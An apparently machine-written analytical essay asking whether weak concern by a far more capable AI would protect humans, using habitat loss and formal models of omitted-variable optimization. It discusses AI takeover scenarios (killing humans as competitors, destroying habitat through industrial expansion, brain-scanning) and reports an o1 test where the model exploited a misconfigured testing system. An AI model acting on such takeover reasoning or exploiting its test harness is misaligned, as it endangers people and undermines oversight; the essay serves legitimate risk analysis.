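# Incidental harm from indifferent optimizers: what habitat loss shows about weak concern for humans

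## What the comparison with habitat loss is meant to test

Incidental harm is harm that someone causes as a side effect of pursuing something else. For example, companies and small farmers on Borneo and Sumatra clear lowland forest where orangutans feed and nest, so that they can plant oil palm for its cheap vegetable oil. Most of the people clearing the forest bear the orangutans no ill will, and many would prefer that the animals live. But they want the land, and a plantation cannot support the orangutans that the forest did. Humane Society International's *Destruction of Primate Habitat*, an old campaign page, describes apes and monkeys across the tropics losing their homes in much the same way, to logging and other clearing.

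Some researchers expect a sufficiently capable AI to harm people incidentally, much as humans harm other species by destroying their habitat. *The Problem*, a 2025 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards advanced AI as an extinction threat, compares humanity's position with that of crabgrass at a construction site. The builders have nothing against the crabgrass, but they want to use the ground for something else.

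Apes are a more informative comparison than crabgrass because people care about apes a little. They give money to reserves, pass laws against killing great apes and sometimes pay more for products that spare the forest. Habitat loss is therefore a long record of how a far more capable party treats weaker ones it cares about slightly. The comparison is meant to test whether that record can help determine when a far more capable agent's weak concern for humans would be enough to protect them.

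### Optimizers, indifference and weak concern

An optimizer is an agent or system that steers the world towards whatever scores best by its objective. It need not have feelings. MIRI uses the example of Stockfish, a chess program that pursues a win whatever its opponent does and changes its plans at once when something blocks them. We can predict its moves without supposing that it longs to win. A palm oil company is an optimizer in a looser sense, since it steers the use of land towards profit. Humanity as a whole fits the definition even less well, because it has no single objective and its treatment of apes results from many decisions by people who want different things.

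An optimizer is indifferent to a party if it gives no value, for or against, to what happens to that party. Such an optimizer can still harm the party, and Nate Soares of MIRI wrote *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) largely to make that point. He considers the objection that an AI might as well mine asteroids, since Earth holds very little energy compared with the rest of the universe. Soares answers that an indifferent AI has no reason to choose between the asteroids and the biosphere (all living things on Earth), and can take both as long as the biosphere yields more energy than it takes to collect. The AI could also destroy the biosphere without touching it, because the Earth would freeze if the AI enclosed the sun to capture its output.

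Weak concern is a real preference that a party be spared, but one with little weight against the agent's other aims. Weight is how much the agent would give up to spare the party, as a share of all it values. A household that would forgo a thousandth of its income to keep orangutans alive gives them a weight of one thousandth. If it prefers living orangutans to dead ones but would forgo nothing for them, that preference affects its choices only when its options are otherwise equally good. As a first approximation, weak concern protects a party when the weight exceeds the share of its resources the agent would lose by leaving the party what it needs to survive, though the exact threshold depends on how the agent trades one aim against another.

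Concern for a weaker party matters most when that party has nothing else to offer. Soares points to horses, whose numbers fell steeply after cars arrived, and argues that the remaining horses are still here because some people enjoy having them around. A commenter on *The Problem* made a more general economic argument that people mostly don't value animals' labour but do value their land, and animals cannot make anyone pay for taking it. The commenter expected humans to end up in the same position with AI systems that no longer needed their work.

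### Side effects and harm done on purpose

People also kill orangutans deliberately, and those deaths need a different explanation from the ones caused by clearing forest. One test is what would change if the victims had never been there. Planters would have cleared the forest anyway and earned just as much, whereas a hunter would have had nothing to kill. A farmer who shoots an orangutan for eating young palms is harder to classify, because the motive is still to protect the crop. But the killing is deliberate, since the farmer aims to remove the animal because it is an obstacle. War and the elimination of a rival belong with these deliberate killings.

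The dangers people attribute to AI also include both incidental and deliberate harm. MIRI lists three. An AI might extract resources people depend on, such as air, water and sunlight. It might remove humans as competitors, because they could build a second AI with different goals. Or it might build industry so fast that waste and heat made the planet uninhabitable. The third is incidental harm in the strict sense, the second is clearly not, and the first is mixed. Taking the sunlight resembles habitat loss, but Eliezer Yudkowsky's line that people are "made of atoms which it can use for something else" describes something closer to hunting, because the body itself is the resource.

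Ryan Greenblatt draws a similar division in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), published by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. People might die because killing them helps an AI seize or hold power, because industrial expansion destroys what they live on, or because the AI wants them dead or wants to change them in a way that amounts to death. Greenblatt thinks that a very small motivation to keep humans alive could prevent most deaths of the second kind but would do little about the other two. If so, habitat loss is mainly evidence about industrial expansion. Orangutans have never been able to threaten a palm oil company or build a competitor to it, so their history is almost no evidence of how an AI would treat a party that might.

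That limit could be severe. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, a page of brief posts on the web forum LessWrong, Levin objects to Greenblatt that humans would fight back, and that they are unlikely to die passively as industry expands around them unless they have lost all power almost at once. This seems right as far as it goes. It means the comparison with wildlife applies only once any struggle is over and one or more AIs face a humanity that can no longer resist. The comparison doesn't help estimate how likely humans are to survive until then.

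### The exchange about monkeys

In August 2025, LessWrong readers commenting on *The Problem* disagreed about what habitat loss implies. One reader could not see why an AI would "want" to destroy humanity, or why anyone should treat catastrophe as the default. A defender of the essay asked why modern humans would want to destroy the habitats of monkeys and apes, their closest living relatives. The defender's answer was that humans never wanted to, but "we had better things to do with the land and the resources". The defender added that the animals' needs did not slow people down even slightly until people had taken something like 96% of everything, and that conservation was contentious even then. The defender gave no source for the 96% and did not say what it is a percentage of, so it is best read as a figure of speech.

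A second commenter accepted most of this but rejected the conclusion, because people do make small sacrifices for monkeys. A billionth of human resources is only about $100,000 a year, and humanity spends more than that on them. The commenter argued that if an AI that had taken over devoted the same share of its resources to humans, that could easily be enough to prevent literal extinction, with some chance of preventing mass deaths as well. The commenter expected such AIs to be less "nice" than people, but still saw perhaps a 40% chance that they would care the tiny amount required.

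Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research then argued more narrowly that the example did not support the defender's claim. Monkeys still exist, so on its face their history suggests that a great many humans would die but some would survive. (Shlegeris mentioned a 90% fall in monkey populations, but the figure was an AI's estimate and should carry little weight.) This exasperated the defender, who had already warned that the analogy was loose and that an AI might well be less kind than people are. The defender also thought the reply missed how bad the milder outcome would be, since wolves of 20,000 years ago, given the choice, would not have chosen the present condition of wolves and dogs. According to a further comment, Shlegeris agreed with much of this and also regarded the survival of a token human population under AI rule as a very bad outcome.

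Much of the dispute arose because one side measured how much habitat people took, while the other measured how much people spend on the animals that are left. Both can be right about the same monkeys. Spending more than a billionth of their resources shows that people's concern is real, but not that it was large enough to pay for what the monkeys needed, which was mostly forest that somebody else wanted. Some conservation programmes cost hundreds of millions of dollars, whereas someone would have saved a rainforest long ago if one person could do it for ten dollars without anybody else's agreement.

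So the optimistic reply needs a second premise, that sparing humans would take a far smaller share of an AI's resources than sparing monkeys takes of people's. Supporters of the reply believe this mainly because an AI could reach vast resources beyond the Earth. Habitat loss cannot confirm the premise, but it can show how protection has varied with how much people had to give up when their concern was weak and the land was valuable.

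The record also does not show whether an AI would have any concern for humans. The defender of the essay called human kindness to other species "part of our weirdness", while Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who replied to Soares in 2023, thinks some slight kindness in an AI is quite plausible. What happened to the forests of Borneo cannot settle that disagreement, but it bears on how much weak concern, if it exists, helps those who depend on it.

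### Decline, mass death, extinction and loss of control

A second source of confusion in the exchange was that "survival" covered several outcomes. Conservationists say a species has declined when its population or range has shrunk. A species may decline for a century and remain common, or lose most of its individuals and still count as surviving. This way of judging survival is poorly suited to people. Conservationists can hope to rebuild a monkey species after a 90% fall in its population, but the same fall among humans would mean more than seven billion fewer people. The pace also matters, because when habitat shrinks over generations, part of the fall in numbers comes from births that never happen. An industrial expansion that took months or years would do nearly all its damage by killing people already alive.

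Extinction is a separate outcome, and a stricter one than casual talk of AI "killing everyone" suggests. In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt counts an outcome as literal human extinction only if every human is dead within 300 years of an AI takeover and because of it. A takeover means that AI systems acting egregiously against their developers' intentions seize effectively all power, other than through deals with humans that the AIs largely honour. Greenblatt also counts people as dead if an AI scans and copies their brains against their will, or alters them so heavily that they have become someone else.

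The remaining outcome is survival without control over one's future. Greenblatt notes that an AI with a slight motivation to keep humans alive might still boil the oceans while keeping people in a shelter. Animals in a reserve already live in roughly this way, since people draw its boundary and can redraw it. Humanity may never have controlled its own future in any strong sense, since nobody decided that farming should displace hunting and gathering or that large states should absorb small communities. But human beings brought about those changes, and some of them could resist or adapt the changes. After a takeover, the future would not have to depend on any human decision.

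Another reason to distinguish these outcomes is that people disagree about which matters most. Soares cares chiefly about what happens to the wider universe, and has said that whether humanity is wiped out or kept in some alien zoo makes little difference by comparison. One commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* replied that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who ends up with the galaxies. Evidence that weak concern prevents extinction but permits mass death would do little to reassure those people.

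### What each kind of evidence can contribute

No single body of evidence covers every step from an agent's slight preference for a population's survival to that population actually surviving. Formal models come closest to an exact answer because they reduce the problem to an agent, an objective and a budget, and show when something the agent values only slightly survives. Their results are only as reliable as their assumptions about the agent. We can only argue about or forecast whether a real AI would resemble the modelled agent, and whether it would care about humans at all. Because there is no precedent, each numerical forecast expresses one person's considered judgement.

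The evidence from nature is different because the events have already happened and people have measured them. Satellite images show where and when forest disappeared, and trade records help connect the cleared land with the beef, soy or palm oil produced on it. Researchers can use both to test the claim that most of the harm is incidental. They can also use records of animal species to distinguish decline from extinction, and to look for species that would have vanished had nobody intervened.

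Establishing that concern made the difference is harder. A forest inside a park may still be standing because of the park, or because it lies on a steep slope that no farmer wanted. Evaluations of protection therefore have to estimate what would have happened without it. They also have to check whether the damage moved to an unprotected place, which is called leakage. A case history may cover only one population, but by following it for decades, a historian or biologist can see what people agreed to give up to protect it and at what point they refused. The populations studied this way are seldom typical, however.

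Field comparisons examine whether a weaker party does better in an area of its own (separation) or in one it shares with others (coexistence). Ecologists have studied this question on farmland, where both arrangements exist and the yields are known. It is uncertain how far their findings apply to humans and AI, partly because people, unlike birds or beetles, would have views about being moved.

Tests of present AI systems are the only evidence here that concerns machines directly. A researcher can give a system a task that puts a bystander's interests at risk, leave those interests out of the instructions, and watch what the system does. People can still correct these systems or switch them off, so good conduct in such a test may not carry over to a system that nobody could stop. Careless conduct is easier to interpret, because it shows a system doing incidental harm even while people can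 still object.

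## Models of what an optimizer does to things it barely values

The simplest agent to model is one that gives a party no weight at all. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) described how such an agent would behave in *Of myths and moonshine*, a short contribution to an online debate about AI. If a system optimizes a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, he wrote, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may find the result highly undesirable. In a longer excerpt, reproduced in AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk*, Russell explains that machines need only be good at making decisions in pursuit of a slightly wrong objective for this worry to apply, whether or not they are conscious.

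Russell wrote "often" rather than "always" because omitted variables don't all go to extremes. They do so when they compete with the objective for something scarce. Suppose a palm oil company plans a district to produce as much oil as possible, and its objective includes neither the forest nor the colour of the office roof. The company will clear all the forest, because every hectare of forest is a hectare without palms, but it will have no reason to repaint the roof, because no colour yields more oil.

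### The omitted-variable theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned this intuition into a theorem. They describe the world by L attributes, and a human's utility rises whenever any of them rises. Raising any attribute uses limited resources, so once those are fully used, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum level. The human acts only through a robot and gives it an objective (the proxy) that depends on fewer than L attributes. The robot then changes the state of the world, within the resource limit, until the proxy is as high as possible.

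They first prove that if this process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its floor. Suppose one missing attribute were still above its floor. The robot could lower it slightly and use the freed budget to raise an attribute that is in the proxy. The new state would be within budget and score higher, so the earlier state could not have been final. This holds however the robot searches and whichever attributes the human forgot.

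Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they put only revenue and quality into the proxy. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. If revenue and quality start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, the total is 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and quality, the total at first rises, and it would reach 20 if all four stood at 5. But the system keeps shifting resources, and if each attribute can fall to zero, it ends with about 7.07 each of revenue and quality and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1.

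The second result concerns how bad things can get for the human. It also requires that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or bad for the human. (Formally, for every u, the feasible states worth at least u to the human must form a compact set.) Diminishing returns are one common reason this holds. Under this condition, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually brings the human's utility down to any given level, provided that the minimum value of some attribute missing from the proxy is low enough. In NeurIPS's public reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), a referee summarizes the result roughly as follows: an optimal agent will do arbitrarily badly if some arbitrarily bad region exists.

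The proviso about floors matters a good deal. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth shows why with a world that contains only happiness, x, and beauty, y. The world is as good as x + y, resources limit it to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and neither quantity can fall below zero. The best feasible world has about 3.32 of each. An agent that maximizes happiness alone ends with 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. This is a loss if the world started with 3 of each, but a small gain if it started with 2 of each. Neth also points out that the compactness condition fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can be, although optimizing a proxy can clearly do harm in such a world too. Neth's own, more modest condition is that some feature the proxy omits is above its minimum today, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today. Most people would readily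 agree that human survival is such a feature.

The first result is the most worrying for a party that an optimizer ignores. The omitted attribute is then the party's habitat, and its lowest value is no habitat at all. Beauty fell to zero from both of Neth's starting points, and the small overall gain from one of them would not make up for the loss to anyone who had depended on beauty.

An unvalued party might survive where the model's assumptions don't hold. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that every attribute uses up resources, which excludes parties that help produce what the optimizer wants. A fruit grower who cares nothing for bees will still keep them if the trees need pollinating. Their second assumption is that the robot always wants more, but a company that wanted only a thousand tonnes of oil would stop clearing land once it had them. They also assume that optimization runs to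 completion, so the theorem doesn't show how soon the damage comes. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) groups their paper with work on limiting capabilities, where the hope is that a flawed objective does less harm if the system optimizes it less hard.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies. The first is to make the robot hold every attribute omitted from the proxy at its starting value. With a suitable proxy, every gain is then a real gain, but nobody knows how to write such a restriction for the many attributes that nobody has listed. The second is to let the human revise the proxy, or switch the robot off, at regular intervals. This fails against a wasteful robot, which could destroy a great deal of one attribute for a tiny gain in another before the human reacted. It can work with an "efficient" robot, which lowers an omitted attribute only when doing so helps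 the proxy. The human puts the attributes that currently matter most into the proxy, lets the robot run briefly, and chooses again. The robot must not change the world faster than the human can respond, and it must not resist correction. Neth objects that people use proxies precisely because they cannot measure everything they care about, so they may not know when to revise one. A more basic problem is that people could not revise an AI's objective after an AI takeover, just as orangutans cannot revise a palm oil company's.

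The model is too simple to serve as a forecast. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) lists what a model would need before it could inform the argument that almost any goal, pursued to the extreme, ends in human extinction. The paper takes no position on whether the argument is right. Humans and their well-being would have to emerge from the model's more basic parts, and extinction would have to be a possible outcome. The agent would have to be able to dismantle nearly anything and have some realistic way round restrictions, such as copying itself or working through others. The theorem instead treats the things people value as basic quantities, and its budget comes from outside the model. Kovarik and colleagues suspect that a model meeting all their requirements might be too complicated to analyse.

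### A small positive weight

The theorem applies only when the weight is exactly zero. Neth notes that it does not directly cover an agent whose objective includes the right features with the wrong weights, and weak concern is one such case. A small positive weight may not be enough to raise the neglected feature above its minimum. In the world of happiness and beauty, suppose the agent maximizes (1 − w)x + wy, where w is the weight on beauty. Beauty settles at 1 when w is one tenth, but when w is one twentieth or less it stays at zero, as it would under indifference, because the first bit of beauty would require giving up more happiness than the agent is willing to lose.

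Survival is closer to all-or-nothing, which makes the arithmetic easier. Scale the agent's values so that they add up to 1. Its other aims are worth 1 − w if they receive all its resources, and the party's survival is worth w. Assume for now that value is linear, meaning that half the resources achieve half as much of the other aims. Leaving the party what it needs takes a share c of the resources. An agent that spares the party gets (1 − w)(1 − c) + w, and one that does not gets 1 − w. Sparing is better when

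w > (1 − w)c, which is the same as w/(1 − w) > c.

When w is small, w/(1 − w) is almost equal to w, so comparing the weight directly with the cost is a good approximation.

An agent that gives another party a weight of one millionth will spare it if doing so takes one billionth of the agent's resources, because the agent gains about a thousand times what it gives up. Greenblatt expects keeping humans alive to take an even smaller share of an AI's resources. If sparing the party takes one tenth of the agent's resources, the agent would lose about a hundred thousand times what it gained, so it does not spare the party. The agent cares equally about the party in both cases, which is why the amount people spend on monkeys could not settle the argument about them.

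### What remains below the threshold

Under linear value, a party that falls just short of the threshold gets nothing. Other kinds of preference leave something behind. Suppose the agent values resources logarithmically, so that each doubling of what an aim receives is worth the same amount, whether the aim has a little or a lot. If the party gets share y and everything else gets 1 − y, the agent maximizes

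(1 − w) ln(1 − y) + w ln y.

At the best division, moving a little more to either side brings no gain, so (1 − w)/(1 − y) = w/y, which gives y = w. The party's share equals its weight, whatever its needs.

If a logarithmic agent gives a party a weight of one millionth, a party that needs one billionth of the resources receives a thousand times what it needs, one that needs two millionths receives half, and one that needs one tenth receives a hundred-thousandth. A linear agent with the same weight would leave the party that needs two millionths nothing. The logarithmic agent always leaves something because its loss grows without limit as the party's share approaches zero. The linear agent values every unit of the party's share equally, so if the first unit is not worth giving up, none is.

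A party's survival may not scale with the resources it keeps. Orangutans left with half their forest might persist in smaller numbers, or they might become too few to last. An agent that cared about their survival, rather than about how much forest they had, would gain nothing by leaving them too little to survive, so it would again face an all-or-nothing choice, even if its other aims were logarithmic. If it gave their survival a fixed value w, it would spare them when w/(1 − w) exceeded −ln(1 − c), which is about 0.105 when c is one tenth and almost exactly c when c is tiny. What an agent leaves the party when its concern is below the threshold therefore depends mainly on the shape of that concern.

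Levin considers it unlikely that an AI would kill billions of people and leave the rest, because its concern would have to be strong enough to rule out extermination yet too weak to prevent billions of deaths. Levin compares this with airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, about half of the fatal ones kill everyone aboard, and only a small minority kill some middling share. The comparison suits a linear agent that faces a single decision about everyone, but it suits a logarithmic agent less well. Even a linear agent could spare only some people if sparing them took far fewer resources than sparing the others, much as forest on a steep slope may outlast forest on flat land.

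### Further conditions for protection

The threshold calculation assumes that there is a single agent, that it has no competitors, that it cares about the party's actual survival, and that it acts on that concern promptly. Each of these assumptions can fail.

The concern has to be for the right thing. People who want orangutans to survive as a species might be content with a few hundred in zoos, which would not help the animals in a forest due for clearing. An AI that valued humanity's survival could likewise satisfy that concern by keeping a small number of people in a shelter. The omitted-variable theorem applies again, since a concern is an objective that may leave things out. If an AI values only the number of living humans, their freedom and comfort are omitted attributes, and any that take resources to provide will tend towards their minimum.

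A weak concern protects existing people only if nothing else satisfies it better. A commenter on the Redwood Research notes asked why an AI that acts on small motivations should act on the one people want. It might also have slight wishes to make the Earth beautiful, fill it with intelligent life or maximize obedience to the law, and existing people could be in the way of all of them. Suppose an AI gives a weight of one millionth to contented minds, and designed minds yield a thousand times as much contentment as humans from the same resources. The AI would devote all the resources that weight justified to designed minds. Greenblatt replied that keeping humans alive would still take few resources even if the AI did something else that destroyed the Earth. The small requirement helps only if the AI also gives some weight to existing people.

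An AI that cares only slightly about humans will protect them only if doing so doesn't set it far back against its rivals. Suppose two AIs of equal size are each doubling their industry every month. If both pause for a month to move people to safety, neither falls behind the other, and each may give up only a billionth of its eventual resources. If only one pauses, it ends up with a third of the total instead of half, losing a third of what it would have had. Placing a weight of one millionth on saving people is easily enough to justify the joint pause, but far too little to justify pausing alone. The lone pause may also save nobody, since the rival can destroy whatever the first AI spared. In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt names an industrial race among AIs that cannot coordinate as one way for a small motivation to fail.

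The agent must also lose very little of what it values by waiting. An agent that discounts the future by 1% a year loses about one part in 1,200 of all it values by waiting a month, more than 800 times the loss that a weight of one millionth would justify. It would accept the wait only if its discount rate were below about 0.0012% a year. Greenblatt adds that impatient AIs would have less reason to take over in the first place, because much of the value would be lost to discounting by the time they succeeded, and that they would be more willing to accept deals with humans.

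Finally, the agent has to act on its minor aims. Greenblatt observes that people and organizations rarely do well at pursuing tiny priorities that take few resources and are unrelated to their main business, partly because even a small task takes effort to arrange. For example, someone who would happily give a dollar to save a forest may never learn whom to pay. Greenblatt thinks AIs running a huge industrial expansion might do better, and considers it possible but unlikely that they would care slightly about humans and never get around to helping them.

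The commenter who raised the rival wishes for the Earth gave another reason for doubt. A system that chooses with some randomness might pick "preserve the Earth" in a quick decision but abandon the idea somewhere in a long plan. If it had a 50% chance of keeping to the idea at each of twenty steps, it would complete the plan about once in a million attempts. A system's stated preference may therefore be a poor guide to what it will carry out. Levin doubts that the calculation would govern a rogue AI at all, because when current systems defy people they have usually lapsed into a hallucinating, psychotic or malicious persona. An AI in that state might kill people even if doing so badly damaged its own interests.

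### Concern spread over many buyers and firms

Concern for a habitat protects it only if the people who decide what happens to it share that concern, and often they don't. Suppose a forest consists of 100 plots, each owned by a different firm that could make $100,000 by clearing it. Keeping the whole forest would cost $10 million in lost profit. A million people buy the firms' palm oil, and each would give $30 to keep the forest standing, or $30 million in total. The owners of each firm would also give $1 million to keep the whole forest, or $100 million across all the firms. Together, buyers and owners would give $130 million, thirteen times what keeping the forest would cost.

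The firms clear the forest anyway. A buyer who switches to another oil removes a millionth of the demand and saves, at best, a millionth of the forest. That is worth three thousandths of a cent to the buyer, too little to cover even a one-cent difference in price. A firm that spares its own plot saves a hundredth of the forest, which is worth $10,000 to its owners, but gives up $100,000. If the orangutans need at least 60 plots to survive, a firm has even less reason to spare its plot, because sparing one plot alone saves no orangutans.

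A government could solve the problem with a $10 levy on each buyer. That would compensate the firms in full and leave every buyer $20 better off by the buyer's own valuation. Without some such arrangement, the combined weight that buyers place on the forest has no effect, because nobody who cares about the whole forest can decide what happens to it.

Much of the damage people have done to habitat may come from decisions being scattered among many people more than from their caring little about it. A single AI in control of everything would not have this problem, and could protect humans with a level of concern that would protect nothing if it were spread over a million buyers. Many AIs, each controlling a small part of the economy, might repeat the human pattern.

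### Does slight caring imply a slight share?

One commenter on the Redwood Research notes argued that an AI that cares slightly about humans would not necessarily give them a small share of its resources. If preserving the Earth means giving up one galaxy that the AI could otherwise have colonized, the loss may be only a billionth of the galaxies within reach, but it is still about a hundred billion stars. Similarly, someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents spends the whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than 1% of it on apples. In the commenter's view, small motivations achieve nothing by default, and matter only if the AI also has diminishing returns to its other aims or a taste for variety.

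Whether a larger universe makes an AI more likely to spare humans depends on how it values galaxies. Suppose each galaxy is worth a to the AI, human survival is worth b, and sparing humans costs k galaxies out of N. If value is linear, the relative weight on humans in the threshold formula, w/(1 − w), is b/(aN), and the cost c is k/N. The condition for sparing humans then reduces to b > ak, which does not depend on N, because a larger universe shrinks the cost share and the relative weight on humans by the same factor. If the AI's other aims are logarithmic in galaxies, losing k of them matters less as N grows, so a fixed value on human survival is eventually enough for the AI to spare humans.

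Another reader of the Redwood Research notes suggested some numbers for an AI of the linear kind. Killing a person counts as −1, and a star put to the AI's own use counts as +1,000. With eight billion people alive, this AI would give up as many as eight million stars to avoid killing everyone, which is far more than one solar system contains and far fewer than a galaxy does. It would spare humanity if that meant giving up a few stars, but not if it meant giving up the galaxy in the first commenter's example. The reader also supposed that a star given to humans would count as only +10, in which case the AI would keep people alive and give them almost nothing else.

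Greenblatt replied that the argument had not assumed diminishing returns. Greenblatt defined an extremely small motivation as a willingness to give up between a billionth and a trillionth of all resources, even on learning that those resources were immense. Somebody who prefers peaches to apples has no such willingness. Greenblatt conceded that an AI that valued only the final arrangement of matter would not bother to keep humans just because they were using the matter first. But people have other kinds of motive. Greenblatt argued that even fairly utilitarian people would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

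The first commenter still thought this kind of caring described some human behaviour well but fit poorly with agents trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for what it achieves. Another participant compared it to scope insensitivity, the human tendency to respond too little to the size of what is at stake, and expected an advanced mind with such a habit to lose many of its abilities. The reply was that an advanced AI's preferences need not be linear or concern only the final arrangement of matter, and might be very unlike a human's.

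This disagreement is partly about what "slight caring" means. If it means being willing to give up a billionth of everything, and sparing humans takes less than that, then an AI that cares slightly would protect them almost by definition. The commenter's point still holds as a warning about evidence, because an AI that reliably preferred a world with humans to an otherwise identical world without them might not give up a single star to keep them. Similarly, a refusal to kill for a galaxy may come from a rule about what one may do to others, which would apply however valuable the galaxy was, rather than from the value placed on their survival.

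A household that cares about wildlife might give a fixed $30 to keep a forest, or it might give a thousandth of its income, however rich it becomes. The fixed sum buys less protection as land becomes more expensive, but the share of income can buy the same amount as long as income rises as fast as the price of land.

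## Arguments and estimates about whether AI would spare humans

Most people who have argued about whether a powerful AI would spare humans agree that doing so would take very little of the resources it could eventually have. They disagree about whether it would care enough to give up even that, and about what form its care would take.

### What sparing humans would take

Soares expected an indifferent AI to burn the biosphere for fuel, even though the Sun offers far more energy, because such an AI would not give up even a tiny gain to spare living things. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, he recalled, without redoing the calculation, that a square metre of biosphere holds about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. Even if that were true everywhere on Earth, the whole biosphere would yield only as much energy as the Sun gives off in about 0.0004 seconds. But extra energy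 early on could let the AI launch its probes sooner and reach some galaxies before the expansion of the universe carried them out of range.

People sometimes argue that superintelligences (AIs far more capable than any human) would leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky responds by imagining an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors, and calculating how much sunlight it would lose by leaving a gap for the Earth. If the Earth has radius R and lies at distance d from the Sun, it catches πR² of the 4πd² over which the sunlight spreads, a share of R²/4d². With R at 6.4 million metres and d at 150 billion, that is about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or just under half a billionth. The same share of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate,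 is $77. Yudkowsky argues that Arnault's wealth alone is no reason to expect him to give a stranger $77, even though he wouldn't notice the loss, and that the size of the solar system is likewise no reason to expect an AI to spare the Earth's sunlight.

The argument concerns only an AI that gives people no weight, and for such an AI it is right. If the AI cared about people, the size of the solar system would hardly matter. Yudkowsky points out that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

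Several commenters noticed that Arnault was an awkward example. One put his charitable giving at around $100 million, which is about 0.06% of his fortune and more than a million times the share that $77 represents. A prediction that he would spare a little for the less fortunate would therefore have been correct. Yudkowsky's defenders replied that Arnault gives to causes he chooses, and that a stranger asking for $77 is not one of them. Another commenter thought humanity's request more sympathetic than a stranger's, since people would be asking to keep something they already had. The example supports both sides a little, because Arnault does give money away, but the total he gives doesn't show whether any particular party will receive a share.

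Humans might not be able to keep their sunlight by paying an AI for it. The economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one makes everything with less labour. In Yudkowsky's example of hot dogs and buns, trade saves the more productive country 1 of its 26 hours of work and the less productive country 5 of its 50. But the law assumes that both countries continue to exist with their own land and workers. It does not guarantee that the weaker party can earn enough to live on, or that buying its products is more profitable than taking its land. If an AI could make more from the Earth's sunlight than people could, it would gain by taking the sunlight.

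A critic of the essay answered that taking things by force has drawbacks too. The AI would have to fight the people it robbed, break the laws and norms that protected them, and risk looking untrustworthy to other AIs, all for raw materials it could find elsewhere. These are good reasons for an AI to trade while humans or rival AIs can still resist or punish theft. Few of these reasons would remain after a takeover by AIs that had reached an agreement among themselves.

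Yudkowsky also gives reasons why an AI would want all the sunlight rather than a few gigawatts. One is that if a company built an AI that settled for a small solar panel in the woods and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another. He also cites a 2024 security test of OpenAI's o1 model, in which the program that o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model found a misconfigured part of the testing system, used it to start a new copy of the program, and had that copy print the answer. This is evidence that training on hard problems produces persistence, but it is much weaker evidence of an unlimited appetite for energy. For that, Yudkowsky relies on a separate argument that an AI with a hundred untidy aims would want ever more energy if even one of those aims always benefited a little from it.

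### The Earth, its people and their copies

In the Redwood Research notes of September 2025, Greenblatt estimates that keeping humans physically alive would set an AI back mainly by delaying its industrial expansion, probably by less than a month and very likely by less than a year. The galaxies within reach take billions of years to slip out of range, so a year's delay would lose about a billionth of them, and a month's delay less than a tenth of that. Greenblatt therefore estimates that AIs would give up well under a billionth of the resources they would eventually control. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano had suggested a similar range, from a billionth down to a trillionth. He guessed the delay would be about a month, and thought that MIRI's assumptions about how fast AI would advance implied hours or days.

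Heat is one reason there would be any delay. The Earth absorbs about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight and radiates the same amount back into space. If industry released another 1% of that as heat, the planet would warm by about 0.7°C. Humanity's present energy use is roughly a hundredth of that extra heat. If industry doubled every month, it would release the extra 1% in under seven months, and as much heat as the Earth receives from the Sun less than seven months after that. Christiano thinks rapid industrialization ruining the climate is a far more plausible danger than the Sun being enclosed.

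To preserve the Earth, then, an AI would have to stop industry there from growing long before that point, and wait until it could expand in space. If it meant to save only the people, it could let the planet heat up and abandon the oceans and forests, but it would have to build sealed, cooled shelters in time and keep them supplied with food and air. It would need neither a habitable Earth nor shelters if it scanned people's brains and ran digital copies of them on computers, which Greenblatt thinks might take about a trillionth of its resources or less.

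An AI that valued computation would have a strong reason to keep digital copies of people's brains instead of keeping their bodies alive. One commenter on the Redwood Research notes supposed that a person needs 100 times their own weight in matter, or about 8,000 kilograms, to live in minimal comfort. The densest computer that the commenter thought achievable could use that much matter to perform about 10³⁹ operations per second. Keeping copies is therefore the way to act on a slight concern for humans that takes the fewest resources, but much of humanity would regard it as being killed, because many people doubt that a copy of their brain would be them.

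All these shares depend on engineering and on what the AI counts as its resources. Yudkowsky gets half a billionth by assuming a gap in the collectors that follows the Earth around its orbit. If the collectors could not move aside in time, the AI would have to leave a ring-shaped gap along the Earth's whole orbit. If the Sun is treated as a point, the share of sunlight passing through that ring would be the Earth's radius divided by its distance from the Sun, or about 4 × 10⁻⁵, which is more than 90,000 times as much. An AI that could draw only on the Sun and gave humans a weight of one millionth would leave the moving gap but not the ring.

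Either gap would be trivial to an AI that weighed the loss against billions of galaxies, but the AI would have to decide before it had any of them. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay made a similar point by imagining an AI willing to pay one dollar for your survival. A dollar would not be enough in an economy rapidly taking the Earth apart, because breathable air and a protected place to live would be expensive manufactured goods. The low estimates of what an AI would lose by sparing humans are persuasive for a patient AI with no rivals, but much less so for one in a hurry.

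### Whether an AI would care

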